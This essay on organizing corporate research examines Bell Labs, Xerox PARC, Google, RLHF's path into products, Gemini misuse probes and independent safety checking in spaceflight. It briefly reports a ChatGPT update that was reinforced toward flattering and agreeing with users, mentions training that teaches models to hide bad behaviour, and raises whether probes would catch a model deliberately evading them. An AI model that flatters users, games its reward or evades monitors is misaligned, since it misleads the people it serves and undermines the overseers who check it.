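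Kelly gave researchers years without a deadline, but everyone at Bell Labs knew that the telephone network needed cheaper, more reliable ways to amplify and switch signals. AI alignment researchers have a less settled goal, because there is no agreement yet on how to measure whether a very capable model is aligned. A manager who protects their projects therefore has less evidence for judging whether one that has no results in its third year needs more time or has failed.

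Kelly thought that science was already being put to use much faster than before. In *The Work and Environment of the Physicist* (1957), he told an audience of physicists that before the twentieth century, discoveries in physics had little effect on society until very long afterwards. AI has shortened the interval between discovery and use again. If a company trains a new frontier model every few months, a two-year project outlasts several product cycles and needs protection, but for far less than thirty years.

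Bell Labs is famous because it succeeded. Historians have written much less about central laboratories that spent money for decades and produced little, so the history of Bell Labs shows that a central laboratory can work but not how often one does.

### After the monopoly

To settle a US government antitrust suit, AT&T gave up its local operating companies on January 1, 1984. It kept Bell Labs, Western Electric and the long-distance business. The operating companies stopped paying the fee, and AT&T now had to fund research from businesses in which it faced competitors. Rivals that did not spend money on thirty-year projects could use it to lower their prices.

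The local companies, regrouped into seven regional ones, set up a joint laboratory called Bellcore. This let them share the cost of research that helped all of them, as the product groups in the example could have done. This arrangement worked while each company had its own territory. As they prepared to compete with one another, they had less reason to pay for a common laboratory, and they sold it in 1997.

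Bell Labs went mostly to Lucent, an equipment maker that AT&T spun off in 1996, and then to Alcatel-Lucent, which withdrew from basic physics research in 2008. Noll (2015) points out in *Memories, A Personal History of Bell Telephone Laboratories* that Bell Labs continued at Murray Hill as Alcatel-Lucent's research and development unit, although some people thought it had ceased to exist once several of its sites closed. Bell Labs kept its name and central placement after the monopoly ended, but it lost its guaranteed income and, with it, the willingness to wait for results.

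An AI company is more like AT&T after 1984 than before. It has strong rivals, and it cannot ask a regulator to add research costs to customers' bills. It can copy the fee by taking a fixed share of every group's revenue or computing power for research before the groups draw up their budgets. But its executives set that share, and they can cut it in any bad quarter. AT&T's executives could also have cut the fee, but they had much less reason to.

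When companies compete, safety research has an advantage over telephone research because the inventor can benefit from being copied. A company that invents a better amplifier loses its lead when a rival copies it. If a rival copies a method for making models more honest, the inventor may also lose some commercial advantage, but the rival becomes less likely to have an accident that could damage the whole industry.

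### What the statistics show about central research

Bell Labs is a single, unusual case. To compare many firms, economists first have to work out which ones have central research, because companies rarely publish this. Some researchers ask firms who pays for the research. Others count the employees in corporate and divisional laboratories, or check whether a firm registers its patents in the name of the parent company or a subsidiary. Eklund (2016) reviews these methods and cautions that indirect measures may not match a firm's real structure. For instance, a company's lawyers might register every patent to the parent for tax reasons while the divisions run the laboratories.

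Argyres and Silverman (2004), in *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge*, predicted that central research would produce inventions with a larger and broader effect on later technology, because researchers who report to head office have a reason to work on things that several divisions can use. Their results supported this prediction but were mixed on a second one, that central researchers would draw on a wider range of earlier technology. Central control of the research budget added to the effect of central reporting. A company that gives its safety researchers a central manager but leaves their budget with the product groups should therefore expect only part of the benefit.

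*Make, Buy, Organize* (Arora, Belenzon and Rios, 2014) applied the patent-registration measure to a large sample of American firms. Centralised firms spent more on research and obtained more patents per dollar of research and development. Decentralised firms relied more on outside knowledge. The two types also differed in how often they bought other companies, how large those companies were and how fully they absorbed them.

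But firms with more patents are not necessarily more successful. In a 2011 working paper, the same three economists reported that decentralised firms had higher sales growth and market value. Other differences between the firms, rather than where they put their research, may explain this. For example, a company that grows by buying others will have fast-rising sales and many subsidiaries with their own laboratories. Firms also choose their structures to suit their business, so a chemical company whose divisions share the same science has more reason to centralise than a conglomerate that makes both jet engines and light bulbs.

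Sales growth and market value are incomplete measures for a safety team because they leave out most of the harm a product does to people who never bought it. But they matter to the people who decide whether to keep the team, so a head of safety who asks for a central budget should expect the finance director to know that decentralised companies often do well.

### What happens when a firm changes its structure

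Following the same firms over time removes some of these differences. In *Organizational Change and the Dynamics of Innovation*, Argyres, Rios and Silverman (2020) used a trade association's annual survey from the 1990s, in which senior research executives reported what shares of the research budget came from corporate headquarters and from the business units. They had usable answers from 96 firms and added other companies in the same industries to make a panel of 670 firms over 20 years. They assumed that the added firms had not changed their structure, and a search of public records for a random sample of those firms found no changes.

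The economists measured how broadly an invention mattered by looking at the technical fields of the later patents that cited it. The score is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each field:

generality = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If every citation comes from one field, the score is 1 − 1² = 0. If the citations are spread evenly over four fields, it is 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75. A matching score, called originality, uses the patents that the invention itself cites, so it measures how widely the inventors searched.

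By these estimates, a firm that moved its entire research budget from the business units to headquarters would raise the average generality of its patents by about 17.8% and their originality by about 8.5%. The originality estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Few firms made so large a change, and two-thirds never moved headquarters' share of the budget by as much as 15 percentage points from one year to the next. However, smaller shifts were also associated with broader patents.

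The study also shows part of how this happens. Argyres and colleagues mapped which inventors in each firm had applied for patents together, and found that the average firm's inventors were divided into about 47 clusters, with no joint patents between clusters. After a firm shifted fully to central budgets, the share of its inventors in the largest cluster rose by about a third. Researchers who needed money from headquarters apparently looked for partners in other divisions. These new links accounted for roughly 13% to 18% of the change in the patents, so much of it could have other causes, such as incentives.

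The effects became clear about three years after a firm centralised its budget and levelled off after five or six. This timing is rough because it comes from only seven firms, all of which had centralised sharply. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after ten months, and its Mission Alignment team lasted about a year and a half. If central safety teams take about as long to build useful connections across a company, OpenAI closed both before they could have shown their value.

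Moving budgets the other way, from headquarters to the business units, had no clear effect on the networks or the patents. Argyres and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that working relationships outlast the structure that produced them. A company that breaks up a central safety team might therefore see no loss for a while, because the former members still call each other, and its managers could wrongly conclude that the team had been unnecessary. This period would be short at a company with turnover as high as Robinson described at OpenAI.

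*On the heels of giants* (2025) also supports the emphasis on connections. It finds that firms whose researchers have links to more of their colleagues build on earlier inventions sooner, although the advantage fades with time. The most useful pattern has tight clusters of researchers at the centre, with a few people connecting them. A safety team whose members work only with each other would be a tight cluster with no one connecting it to other groups.

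Argyres and colleagues do not claim that centralising the budget caused the changes. A new chief executive who believes in science might centralise the money and hire bolder researchers in the same year. They also point out that broader inventions are not always better, since some firms do best by improving what they already sell.

### Development is a different matter

Most corporate R&D spending goes to development, the work of turning knowledge into a particular product. Yang and colleagues cite official figures showing that American firms spent nearly 80% of their R&D money on development in 2018, 14% on applied research and 6% on basic research. They suspected that centralising development would have different effects from centralising research, and tested this inside a large information and communications technology company they call StarCo.

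StarCo had long run a central laboratory for exploratory research, with separate development units in each business. In the mid-2000s it moved most of the development units into one central organisation. Few if any of the inventors changed location, so the move mainly changed who had authority over them. Some development stayed with the business units, which gave the economists a comparison group. They examined more than 12,000 inventions from the four years before the change and the four years after.

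The reorganisation was meant to stop different projects from building the same thing, and it seems to have worked. To measure duplication, the economists compared each invention's title with the titles of all earlier ones. Relative to the units that stayed put, similarity in the centralised units fell by 9% to 19% of the average. Titles are a crude guide, but StarCo's patent reviewers also became less likely to reject the central unit's inventions for being similar to something the company already had.

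But centralisation also meant that fewer inventions reached customers. Overall, about 23% of the inventions StarCo sought to patent ended up in a product or an industry standard. For the centralised units, the chance of this fell by 7 to 14 percentage points relative to the comparison group. One research head told the economists that people in the central unit "developed features that no product really at the end of the day used". The fall was largest for technology that users could see or touch, such as user interfaces. For other technology, it was much smaller, with no clear statistical effect.

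StarCo tended to centralise work on general technologies and leave work on specific products where it was, so its choice of units was not random. The economists repeated the analysis with closely matched inventions, and with hardware teams that did similar work in both places, and the effect held up or grew. The evidence still comes from one company, and that structure lasted only four years. But the study is more useful than the patent statistics for judging safety work, because it measures whether anyone used the invention.

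### Applying this to AI safety work

Alignment and interpretability research with no near-term use is the safety work most like that of StarCo's central laboratory and Bell Labs. Its benefits come late and are spread across every product, and product managers have good reason to borrow its staff. It has the strongest claim to a central budget, a manager with no launch deadlines, and a rule that nobody can take its staff without approval from the top of the company.

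Alignment training for the next model is closer to development. One organisation trains the model that all the products use, so it already gets most of the benefit and can justify the cost. These researchers need access to the training runs more than they need distance from them. The danger is that managers will cut their work short when a run is late. A separate budget would not prevent that, but a release gate that requires the work to be finished might.

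StarCo's experience suggests leaving the safeguards that customers notice with the product groups and centralising those they never see, including the monitors for misuse across accounts. When StarCo centralised development, inventions that customers could see suffered most. Customers also see some safeguards, such as the wording of a refusal or the check that stops a legitimate security researcher from working. For other safeguards, a central team can prevent duplicated work. Five product groups could easily build five filters against the same biological-weapons requests, when one central team could build a better filter at lower cost.

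StarCo differs from an AI company in two ways. StarCo's business units could decline to use what the central unit made, whereas an AI company can require every product to run a safeguard, such as a filter. The requirement does not ensure that the filter suits the product, and staff who find it clumsy will press for exceptions. StarCo also treated duplication as waste, but an AI company might reasonably pay for two monitors built by separate teams, because they may miss different things. Five copies of the same monitor would still be a waste, because they would all miss the same things.

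Patents are a poor guide to the value of alignment research in particular. Safety researchers mostly publish papers or share results inside the company. Some of their most useful findings are negative, for example that a popular training method only teaches a model to hide bad behaviour, and such findings don't get patented. The benefit may also be an accident that never happens. The studies of central research therefore support only the claim that central funding encourages people to work on problems the whole company shares. Patent data cannot show whether those people then solve the right safety problem.

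Dangerous-capability evaluation also needs protection, but for a different reason. Evaluators work to a particular model's schedule, so uninterrupted years matter less to them than managers who will not punish an unwelcome result.

### The 20% pledge

AI researchers need time on the company's specialised chips, a resource Bell Labs never had to ration. Without it, an alignment researcher can do little more than think. Chips are also easier to take away than people, because an administrator can reassign a cluster in an afternoon, while moving a researcher to another team takes a conversation and some weeks of adjustment.

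In July 2023, OpenAI seemed to address this by promising its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" for use over the next four years. That is narrower than a fifth of the company's computing power, which is how many people remember the promise. OpenAI did not say how it would count the 20%, and the possible readings imply very different amounts of compute.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year, and its total doubled every year after that. These figures are invented, but such rapid growth is normal for a leading AI company. Over four years it would have 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units to use.

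| Reading of the pledge | Units for safety research over four years | Share of all computing power |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything the company has each year | 300 | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 amount, every year | 80 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of the 2023 amount, once, spread over four years | 20 | 1.3% |

The words "secured to date" rule out the first reading, which is how most outsiders understood the promise. A promise fixed to the 2023 amount becomes a smaller share of the company's total compute each time it buys more chips.

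Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that Superalignment never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The same people said the company never made clear how to calculate the figure. They were anonymous, and some may have left unhappy, but Leike said publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". On a generous reading, OpenAI could have planned to provide most of the computing power in later years, so that giving the team little in the first year didn't break its promise, but it dissolved the team before those years came.

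AT&T collected its research fee before the operating companies could spend the money, but Superalignment had no such control over its chips. It had to ask for them, and the people who decided were also responsible for training the next model and serving customers. Having the company's chief scientist as a leader was evidently not enough to get those requests approved. The company could have made a firmer promise by specifying a number of chip-hours for each quarter and naming a safety manager to control them. It could still have lent out idle chips, as long as that manager could call them back.

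The 2026 figures, OpenAI's estimate for monitoring and Kolter's count of safety staff, do not show how many chips or people OpenAI has set aside for research questions that will still be open after its next few models. The monitoring estimate also happens to be 20%, but it covers the ongoing supervision of today's models and rises with their use.

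## Moving results into products: Xerox PARC and the ways research is transferred

Protecting a research project keeps it alive, but someone still has to put the result into a product. Most of StarCo's inventions never got that far, and centralising development made this worse. The usual cautionary example is the Palo Alto Research Center, or PARC, which the copier company Xerox opened in California in 1970. Xerox made a great deal of money from PARC's laser printer, despite the popular story that PARC's researchers invented modern office computing and Xerox gained nothing from it. Xerox failed with another PARC invention, the Alto personal computer. PARC had both machines working by 1973, so comparing them shows more about transfer than looking at either alone.

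According to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985), PARC's work was not even loosely connected to what Xerox was selling. Researchers were free to choose their own projects, and a project grew if its originator could persuade colleagues to join. Executives at Scientific Data Systems, a computer maker Xerox had just bought, wanted the money spent on products they could sell, but History of Computer Communications records that Xerox overruled them.

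### The laser printer

The laser printer began outside PARC. Gary Starkweather, an optical engineer at Xerox in New York State, fitted a laser scanner to a copier in 1967. Starkweather (1997) recalled in *Birth of the laser print* that people at Xerox objected to his project because it didn't look like a copier. The project also threatened an existing printer, of which Xerox had made 700. According to Hagerty (2020) in *Gary Starkweather Invented a Laser Printer at Xerox*, his boss told him it was a terrible idea.

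George White, a vice president in the copier business, thought nobody there would listen to Starkweather. He asked Jack Goldman, the head of research, to take him. Starkweather and a few colleagues moved to PARC, where they had a printer working in 1971. The central laboratory protected an idea that the product side would probably have dropped.

Starkweather designed the printer so that Xerox could easily make it. He put the laser inside an existing copier and kept the same toner and light-sensitive surface to avoid needless expense. Most of his machines could still make copies, which he called "a smart thing to do in a company like Xerox". PARC's staff then used one of the printers for their own work. It served more than a hundred people for four years, and Starkweather thought seeing it in daily use was what convinced visiting executives.

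Xerox had a rival project in Rochester, New York, where about 30 people were building a printer around a cathode-ray tube, the glass tube used in old television sets. Starkweather, who had two or three people, proposed a contest in which both machines would print the same pages, including graph paper, and the tube could not draw a clean right angle. Goldman gave his own lobbying more credit for the laser printer's selection. In 1974, a week before a product committee was due to choose, he thought it was leaning towards the tube, so he flew the vice presidents for planning and marketing to California overnight to see the laser printer, which the committee then chose.

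Xerox launched the 9700 printer in 1977, at $295,000. It suited the way the company already made money very well. Since 1959, Xerox had leased out copiers cheaply and charged for each copy above a monthly allowance, so it earned more when customers made more copies. The 9700 had to print 300,000 pages a month to break even, and the average machine printed 1.5 million. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom (2002), in *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation*, write that the high-speed copier model "worked beautifully" for the printer.

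Even so, Xerox took six years to get from a working machine to a product. In 1972 it declined to bid for an order from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for five laser printers, because it might have lost $150,000 on repairs. PARC also proposed fitting lasers to some of the 25,000 old copiers that customers had returned, but Xerox cut the copiers up for scrap.

### The Alto

PARC's researchers had the first Alto running in April 1973. It was a personal computer with a mouse and a screen that could show graphics, and a network linked it to other Altos and to the laser printer. By 1976 Xerox had about 200 in use. PARC proposed a mass-produced version, the Alto III, but Xerox turned it down on August 18, 1976.

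Goldman supported PARC's computers, including the Alto, as well as the printer. When he won the argument over the printer, copier engineers could build it, and salespeople already knew the customers. But no group at Xerox was ready to build and sell the Alto. The company had closed Scientific Data Systems in 1975, and until 1976 it had no development organisation to turn PARC's prototypes into products. Warren Teitelman, a PARC researcher, said he and his colleagues had "assumed that someone was going to pick it up".

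The nearest candidate was the Office Products Division in Dallas, which sold word processors. According to GUIdebook's *Xerox xooms toward the office of the future*, the division's products were expensive, out of date and hard to use, while top management kept demanding growth. Because the division was missing its targets, it had little time for an unfamiliar computer that wouldn't bring in money by the page.

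In 1977, PARC put on a lavish demonstration of its inventions for Xerox's managers at a conference in Florida, after rehearsing on a Hollywood sound stage. Goldman said it went very well, but that "the company couldn't bring them to market". Larry Tesler, another researcher, later spent a year flying around the country with a portable computer from PARC. Executives promised to buy thousands but sent him on to other executives, and he eventually gave up. The printer demonstration had worked because the people Goldman flew to California had to make a decision the following week.

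Xerox eventually built a product on the Alto's ideas, the Star, which it introduced in 1981. The Star cost $16,995, and a system for three users cost more than $100,000 with its network and printer. Xerox sold it much as it sold copiers, as a complete system for large corporations, and customers could not add other companies' equipment or software. IBM introduced its Personal Computer the same year, at about $1,600 for a basic machine, and encouraged other companies to make software and accessories for it. The Alto III might also have failed, since it would have been expensive too, but Xerox would have learned about the market five years earlier.

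### What Xerox gained

IEEE Spectrum concluded in 1985 that profits from the laser printer had more than repaid Xerox's first ten years of investment in PARC. Hagerty puts revenue from Xerox's 9700 laser printer at more than $1 billion a year. The engineering history site ETHW claims that the printer paid for every other PARC project "many times over". None of these sources shows PARC's accounts, but Xerox clearly got its money back. The Computer History Museum's *Laser Printers* notes that IBM and Canon soon made laser printers too, so Xerox had to share the business.

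A commercial laboratory can therefore waste most of its inventions and still be a good investment, if one of them is valuable enough. A safety team can't count on one success to make up for its unused work. If a company adopts an excellent filter for biological-weapons requests but ignores a method for detecting deception, the filter does nothing to help detect deception.

### The companies that left Xerox

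Some of PARC's researchers took their inventions elsewhere. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom drew on a survey of 35 companies formed from 1979 onwards to sell technology from Xerox's laboratories. They looked closely at six, of which four did well and two did badly.

| Company | What it first offered or planned | What it ended up doing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Com | Network equipment sold by its own sales force | Network cards for IBM PCs, sold through independent dealers | Success |
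| Adobe | Complete publishing systems | Software licensed to printer and computer makers | Success |
| SynOptics | Fibre-optic networks | Faster networks on wiring customers already had | Success |
| Documentum | Document software built on PARC's existing programs | New software that ran on customers' own equipment | Success |
| Metaphor | Complete database systems | Much the same | IBM bought it for less than investors had put in |
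| LiveWorks | Electronic whiteboards | Much the same | Closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars |

Xerox had reasons for letting these technologies go. Adobe's founders, John Warnock and Charles Geschke, spent more than a year trying to persuade the head of Xerox's printing division to make their page-description software an open standard. He could not see how Xerox would make money by giving it away, and Chesbrough and Rosenbloom think he may have been right about Xerox. Adobe could profit from the software because it had no printer business to protect. By June 2000, near the top of a stock-market bubble, investors valued both Adobe and 3Com more highly than Xerox.

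Chesbrough and Rosenbloom argue that Xerox's success led its managers to judge each new technology by whether it could make money the way copiers did. The four successful companies dropped that approach or changed their first plans, while the two that failed hardly changed. However, Chesbrough and Rosenbloom chose these six for variety, knowing how they had turned out, and say the six do not represent the other 29. They also warn that some companies tried new business models and failed anyway.

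*The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies* (Chesbrough, 2003) covers all 35 spin-offs. Those with more venture capitalists on their boards did better financially, and those with a Xerox insider as chief executive did worse. Interviews suggested that the way Xerox managed its spin-offs kept them looking for customers close to Xerox's own business. Venture capitalists also try to choose companies that will succeed, which could explain part of the difference.

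A safety method needs a manager who will be better off for adopting it, though it doesn't usually need its own customers. If top management judges a product head by how many people use a chatbot, the head gains from a method that makes the chatbot more helpful, as with the laser printer, but not from one that makes it slower or makes it refuse more requests, as with the Alto. A researcher can sometimes redesign the method to fit, as Starkweather did. Otherwise top management has to change what it rewards or require the method.

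### Research inside product engineering at Google

A company can also avoid the handover by having the same people do the research and build the product. *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* (Spector, Norvig and Petrov, 2012) describes how Google did this. Its teams usually wrote code for the real service, or something close to it, from the first day. The same team often developed an idea, built the software and helped run it. Google divided long projects into shorter steps, each with a result it could measure and perhaps sell.

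At Google, product engineers most often did the research themselves when they ran into a problem nobody had solved. MapReduce, a system for spreading a calculation over thousands of computers, came about this way. In other cases, a research team ran the service itself, as with Google Translate, or worked with engineers, as on the algorithms that select advertisements. YouTube's engineers took over methods for recognising copied audio and video after researchers had shown that they worked at full scale. Projects also moved from engineering to research. A research team took over YouTube's recommendations, which several engineering groups had worked on, because the problem needed more time and mattered to more than one group. Starkweather had moved to PARC for much the same reason.

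Welsh (2012), in *Google's hybrid approach to research*, agrees that this arrangement lets research affect products easily and quickly. But Spector and his colleagues were describing their own employer and did not compare it with other companies. They also admitted that researchers so close to products could "get drawn in and miss new developments". They thought the model probably favoured small improvements and might fail where progress required large leaps in very different directions. Their example of a larger leap was Google's self-driving car project, which later became a separate company, Waymo.

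Like Xerox with the Alto, Google invented a technology that another company was first to popularize. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Close contact with product teams helped them use it to improve existing services such as translation and search, but OpenAI was first to turn it into a hugely popular chatbot.

### Five ways to hand over a result

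The most direct method is to move people with the project. Researchers know many things they have never written down, such as which settings broke the last version, and the new team can ask them if they move too. But either the laboratory loses them, or they stay and spend their time looking after old work. Alan Kay, who led one of PARC's research groups, thought the latter had happened after Xerox rejected the Alto III. He had wanted to discard the Altos after three years and build machines ten times faster, but researchers kept working on the Alto and trying to get their past projects out as products. Kay called this "the reason for our downfall".

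Joint teams put researchers and product engineers on the same project before anyone has settled the design. Subramonyam and colleagues found that successful AI teams delayed committing to a solution, which gave designers and engineers time to influence each other's work. The members of a joint team need to agree on what counts as finished. The team also fails if they still report to two managers with different priorities, because work for the less demanding manager gets only the time left over.

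In rotation, a researcher joins a product group, or an engineer joins the research group, for a fixed period and then returns. Bell Labs' factory postings had some of the same benefits. PARC had little turnover in the 1970s, and Kay compared it to an organism living in its own waste. There is less evidence about rotation than about the other methods, but it has two clear weaknesses. A product manager whose launch is late will want to keep a useful visitor, so the return date has to be firm. What the visitor learns also goes out of date as the models change.

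Researchers can also build tools that engineers choose to use. When Dan Ingalls demonstrated a fast way to move blocks of an image around the Alto's screen, colleagues asked him for the code, and within two months people were using it throughout PARC. A tool like this spreads without a committee because it saves its users work. Safety tools often create work instead. Engineers will adopt a program that finds the cause of a model's bad behaviour, but few will volunteer to use a monitor that interrupts their training runs.

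Finally, a company can name a receiving team before the research is finished, so that someone is responsible for making the result work and maintaining it. PARC had no such team until 1976. But the team can change its mind. One of Xerox's development organisations was supposed to build the Dorado, the Alto's much faster successor, and decided not to, so PARC's researchers had to build it themselves.

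### A Norwegian team before the handover

A recent case shows how much can go wrong even when a team has been named to receive the work. In *Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team*, Stray, Østvold and colleagues (2026) studied a Norwegian bank and insurer with about 2,300 employees. The company set up a temporary team of seven to build AI into its existing products. One project partly automated the handling of insurance documents, and a permanent team of about ten would eventually take it over. The researchers held 18 interviews with 15 people and spent ten days in each team's office.

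Separation helped the innovation team explore. It could choose its own tools and schedule, and it had its own data scientists, so it did not have to wait for a central analytics department. One member said if the team had to maintain what it built, "the innovation curve" would "flatten out".

The project strained the innovation team's relationship with the permanent team, whose own work plan did not include it. One member of the permanent team said they might manage to spend "ten percent, on the side" on AI. The innovation team needed the permanent team's approval for each change to the existing software, and at one point a developer had to stop work to wait for it. At a review meeting, members wrote that working with the other team "felt a bit like a cold shoulder sometimes". The permanent team had complaints too. The innovation team connected an AI component to an application that advisers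 used every day, and the advisers noticed disruptions before the developers on the two teams had spoken directly. The product managers had been holding status meetings, but these did not replace direct contact between the developers.

The company's data scientists also faced a technical barrier because they wrote in Python, while its security rules and standards covered only Java. Staff said reviewers rejected one finished AI system until someone translated it into Java. An AI safety team could have the same trouble if it tests a monitor on a research copy of a model and the product runs on different software.

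Moving the permanent team to the floor below the innovation team made no difference, according to one of its members. Stray and colleagues recommend seating the particular people who depend on each other together, and including time for the project in the receiving team's own plan. They finished collecting data in March 2026, before the handover, so they cannot say whether the handover succeeded.

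### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety result to reach a product. People compare two examples of a model's behaviour and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the original model to score highly on it. This lets people teach goals they can recognise but would struggle to write down as rules.

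Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues described the method in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Most of them were on the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and they had no product in mind. With about 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Over the next three years, Christiano and others at OpenAI, still working in a research team, applied the method to language models, for example to write better summaries.

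OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model in 2020, which gave the researchers customers to learn from. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021 and led its alignment team, which used customers' requests to train a version of GPT-3 called InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for its customers and said this was the first time its alignment research had gone into its product. A research group under John Schulman used a very similar method for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November.

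So the method moved from safety teams to an alignment team working with customer data, and then to researchers training a model for the public. This combined several of the ways research is transferred. Leike moved with the research, customers supplied the problems, and other researchers could reuse the code and ideas. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, which used RLHF to train Claude.

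But RLHF, like the laser printer, offered an improvement that customers noticed immediately, so nobody had to fight to get it adopted. Its history is therefore weak evidence that a safety method with no commercial benefit would move into products as easily.

The people who receive a method can also change what it does. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept this behaviour in check. A method for teaching a model what people want was now partly training it to get thumbs-up ratings. Researchers who invent a safety method may need to keep checking it after they hand it over.

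### Probes in Gemini

Google's use of probes to monitor its Gemini models is a more recent example. A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a model calculates as it runs. In the simplest version, it multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. The model calculates these numbers anyway, so a probe takes far less computation than having a second language model read every conversation.

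Interpretability researchers had used probes for years to study what models represent. Google DeepMind's interpretability group then set up an applied team, partly to help colleagues build probes to detect cyberattacks. Like DeepMind's other safety researchers, the team sat in the laboratory that develops Gemini, not in a product group. The team found that probes trained on short inputs often failed on very long ones, and *Building Production-Ready Probes* describes new designs to fix this. The work informed the probes that Google now uses to monitor Gemini for misuse.

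*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits a separate Google workstream, Gemini Introspection, with adding the probes to the live service, and names 15 people who worked on it. The transfer was a joint effort, with the researchers and the receiving team collaborating throughout. Fifteen people is a lot for a classifier that is little more than a weighted sum, which suggests how much work remains after a safety method succeeds in the laboratory.

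That work also has to continue. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe system that applies one fixed policy on cyber misuse to one model. Extending it to biological weapons would take new training data, a clear policy and separate tests. A company therefore needs a permanent team to maintain its probes, rather than leaving the work to the original researchers in their spare time.

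### Does transfer change what researchers work on?

Researchers who want their work used have a reason to choose problems that a product group already has. Research at PARC shifted this way without a manager ordering it. Kay's group designed its programming language, Smalltalk, for children, but as the group became interested in distributing it more widely, the language became a tool for professional programmers. Kay complained that children could not use the 1980 version.

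Interpretability research has recently moved towards problems that researchers can test now. In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team now prefers work it can check on today's models, using measurable tasks linked to a specific safety goal. He pointed to a case at Anthropic where a simple technique worked better than complex ones.

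This is different from working on whatever will ship soonest. A team can test a method for detecting deception on a current model years before any product needs it, and Nanda argued from the need to get reliable feedback and make advanced AI safe, and did not mention sales. Still, both changes favour problems that already exist over those nobody can yet fully test, such as how to supervise a model much more capable than its supervisors.

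RLHF left that problem unsolved. It depends on people judging which of two answers is better, which they may be unable to do when they can't understand the model's work. OpenAI put the method into its products in 2022 but left the unsolved part to the short-lived Superalignment team. The cyber-misuse probes have a similar gap. They are designed to detect people trying to misuse a model, and it is not known whether they would catch a model that was deliberately evading them.

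A company can reduce this drift by keeping some researchers on questions that have no receiving team yet, and by judging them on what they learn.

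## Independent and embedded checking in spaceflight, aviation, software and auditing

A researcher needs a product group's goodwill to get it to adopt a method, but a checker may have to lose that goodwill by telling the group that its product isn't ready. Other industries have long argued about whether checkers should belong to the group whose work they check. NASA, Boeing and the big software companies have tried different arrangements, and official investigators have documented some of the failures in detail.

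A check can fail because the checker misses the problem, doesn't report it to anyone who can stop the work, or reports it to managers who go ahead anyway. Finding problems takes skill, time and detailed knowledge, which are easier to get by working close to the builders. Whether checkers report a problem depends partly on how the report will affect them, and therefore on who sets their pay. Whether anyone acts on the report depends on the authority and incentives of the person who receives it. Moving checkers into a separate team could make them more honest but less well informed.

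### Managerial, financial and technical independence

In engineering, verification means checking that a product meets its requirements, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers publishes a widely used standard for both. The current edition, IEEE (2025), covers systems, software and hardware, and its requirements vary with the level of risk.

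Some projects hand this work to outsiders and call it independent verification and validation, or IV&V. Jabatan Digital Negara's *Definition of IV&V*, guidance from the Malaysian government's digital department, says that the outsiders must be "technically, managerially, and financially independent" of the developers. In practice, the three forms of independence mean the following:

- Managerial independence means that the checkers' manager is outside the development organisation. The checkers decide what to examine and how, and can send their findings to top management without asking the developers first.
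- Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget, so the developers cannot cut it after an unwelcome finding.
- Technical independence means that the checkers work out for themselves what the product should do and how it could fail, preferably with their own tools. Checkers who borrow the developers' assumptions will tend to make the same mistakes.

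A team can have one form of independence without the others. A safety office that answers to the chief executive but is funded by fees from product groups has only managerial independence. An outside firm with its own money has no technical independence if it only reads the developers' test results. The standard's 2004 edition, IEEE (2005), describes several arrangements between full independence and almost none. The weakest is "embedded" checking, in which people from the development organisation work beside the developers and mainly check that they follow procedures.

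The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, call independence the "most misunderstood" characteristic of independent verification and validation (IV&V). They warn that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut back on IV&V when a project needs more of it.

NASA's *SWE-141* requires independent verification and validation of the software for the agency's most important projects. If a project team wants to relax that requirement, the agency's safety chief has to make sure that the checks stay independent. NASA justifies the expense mainly on technical grounds. Its handbook notes that people with new tools and a new perspective found problems in the shuttle and the space station well after both were in operation, although the agency's best engineers had worked on them. NASA is praising its own programme, but it has had more reason than most organisations to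 study failed checks.

### Challenger and the silent safety staff

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, called one chapter of its 1986 report "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, its members realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the night before the launch, when Thiokol's engineers warned that cold weather could stop the O-rings from working.

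NASA's safety staff had little independence. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to the supervisors responsible for preparing shuttles for flight. The agency's chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety and a staff of 20, one of whom spent 25% of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, while another spent 10%.

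The safety staff missed a pattern in records they already had. During the first nine shuttle flights, inspectors found only one case of O-ring trouble in the type of joint that later failed. From the tenth flight to Challenger's last, the twenty-fifth, they found it on more than half. Nobody analysed the trend. Marshall's quality director, Wiley Bunn, said that it "just jumps off the page at you" when the data are put together properly.

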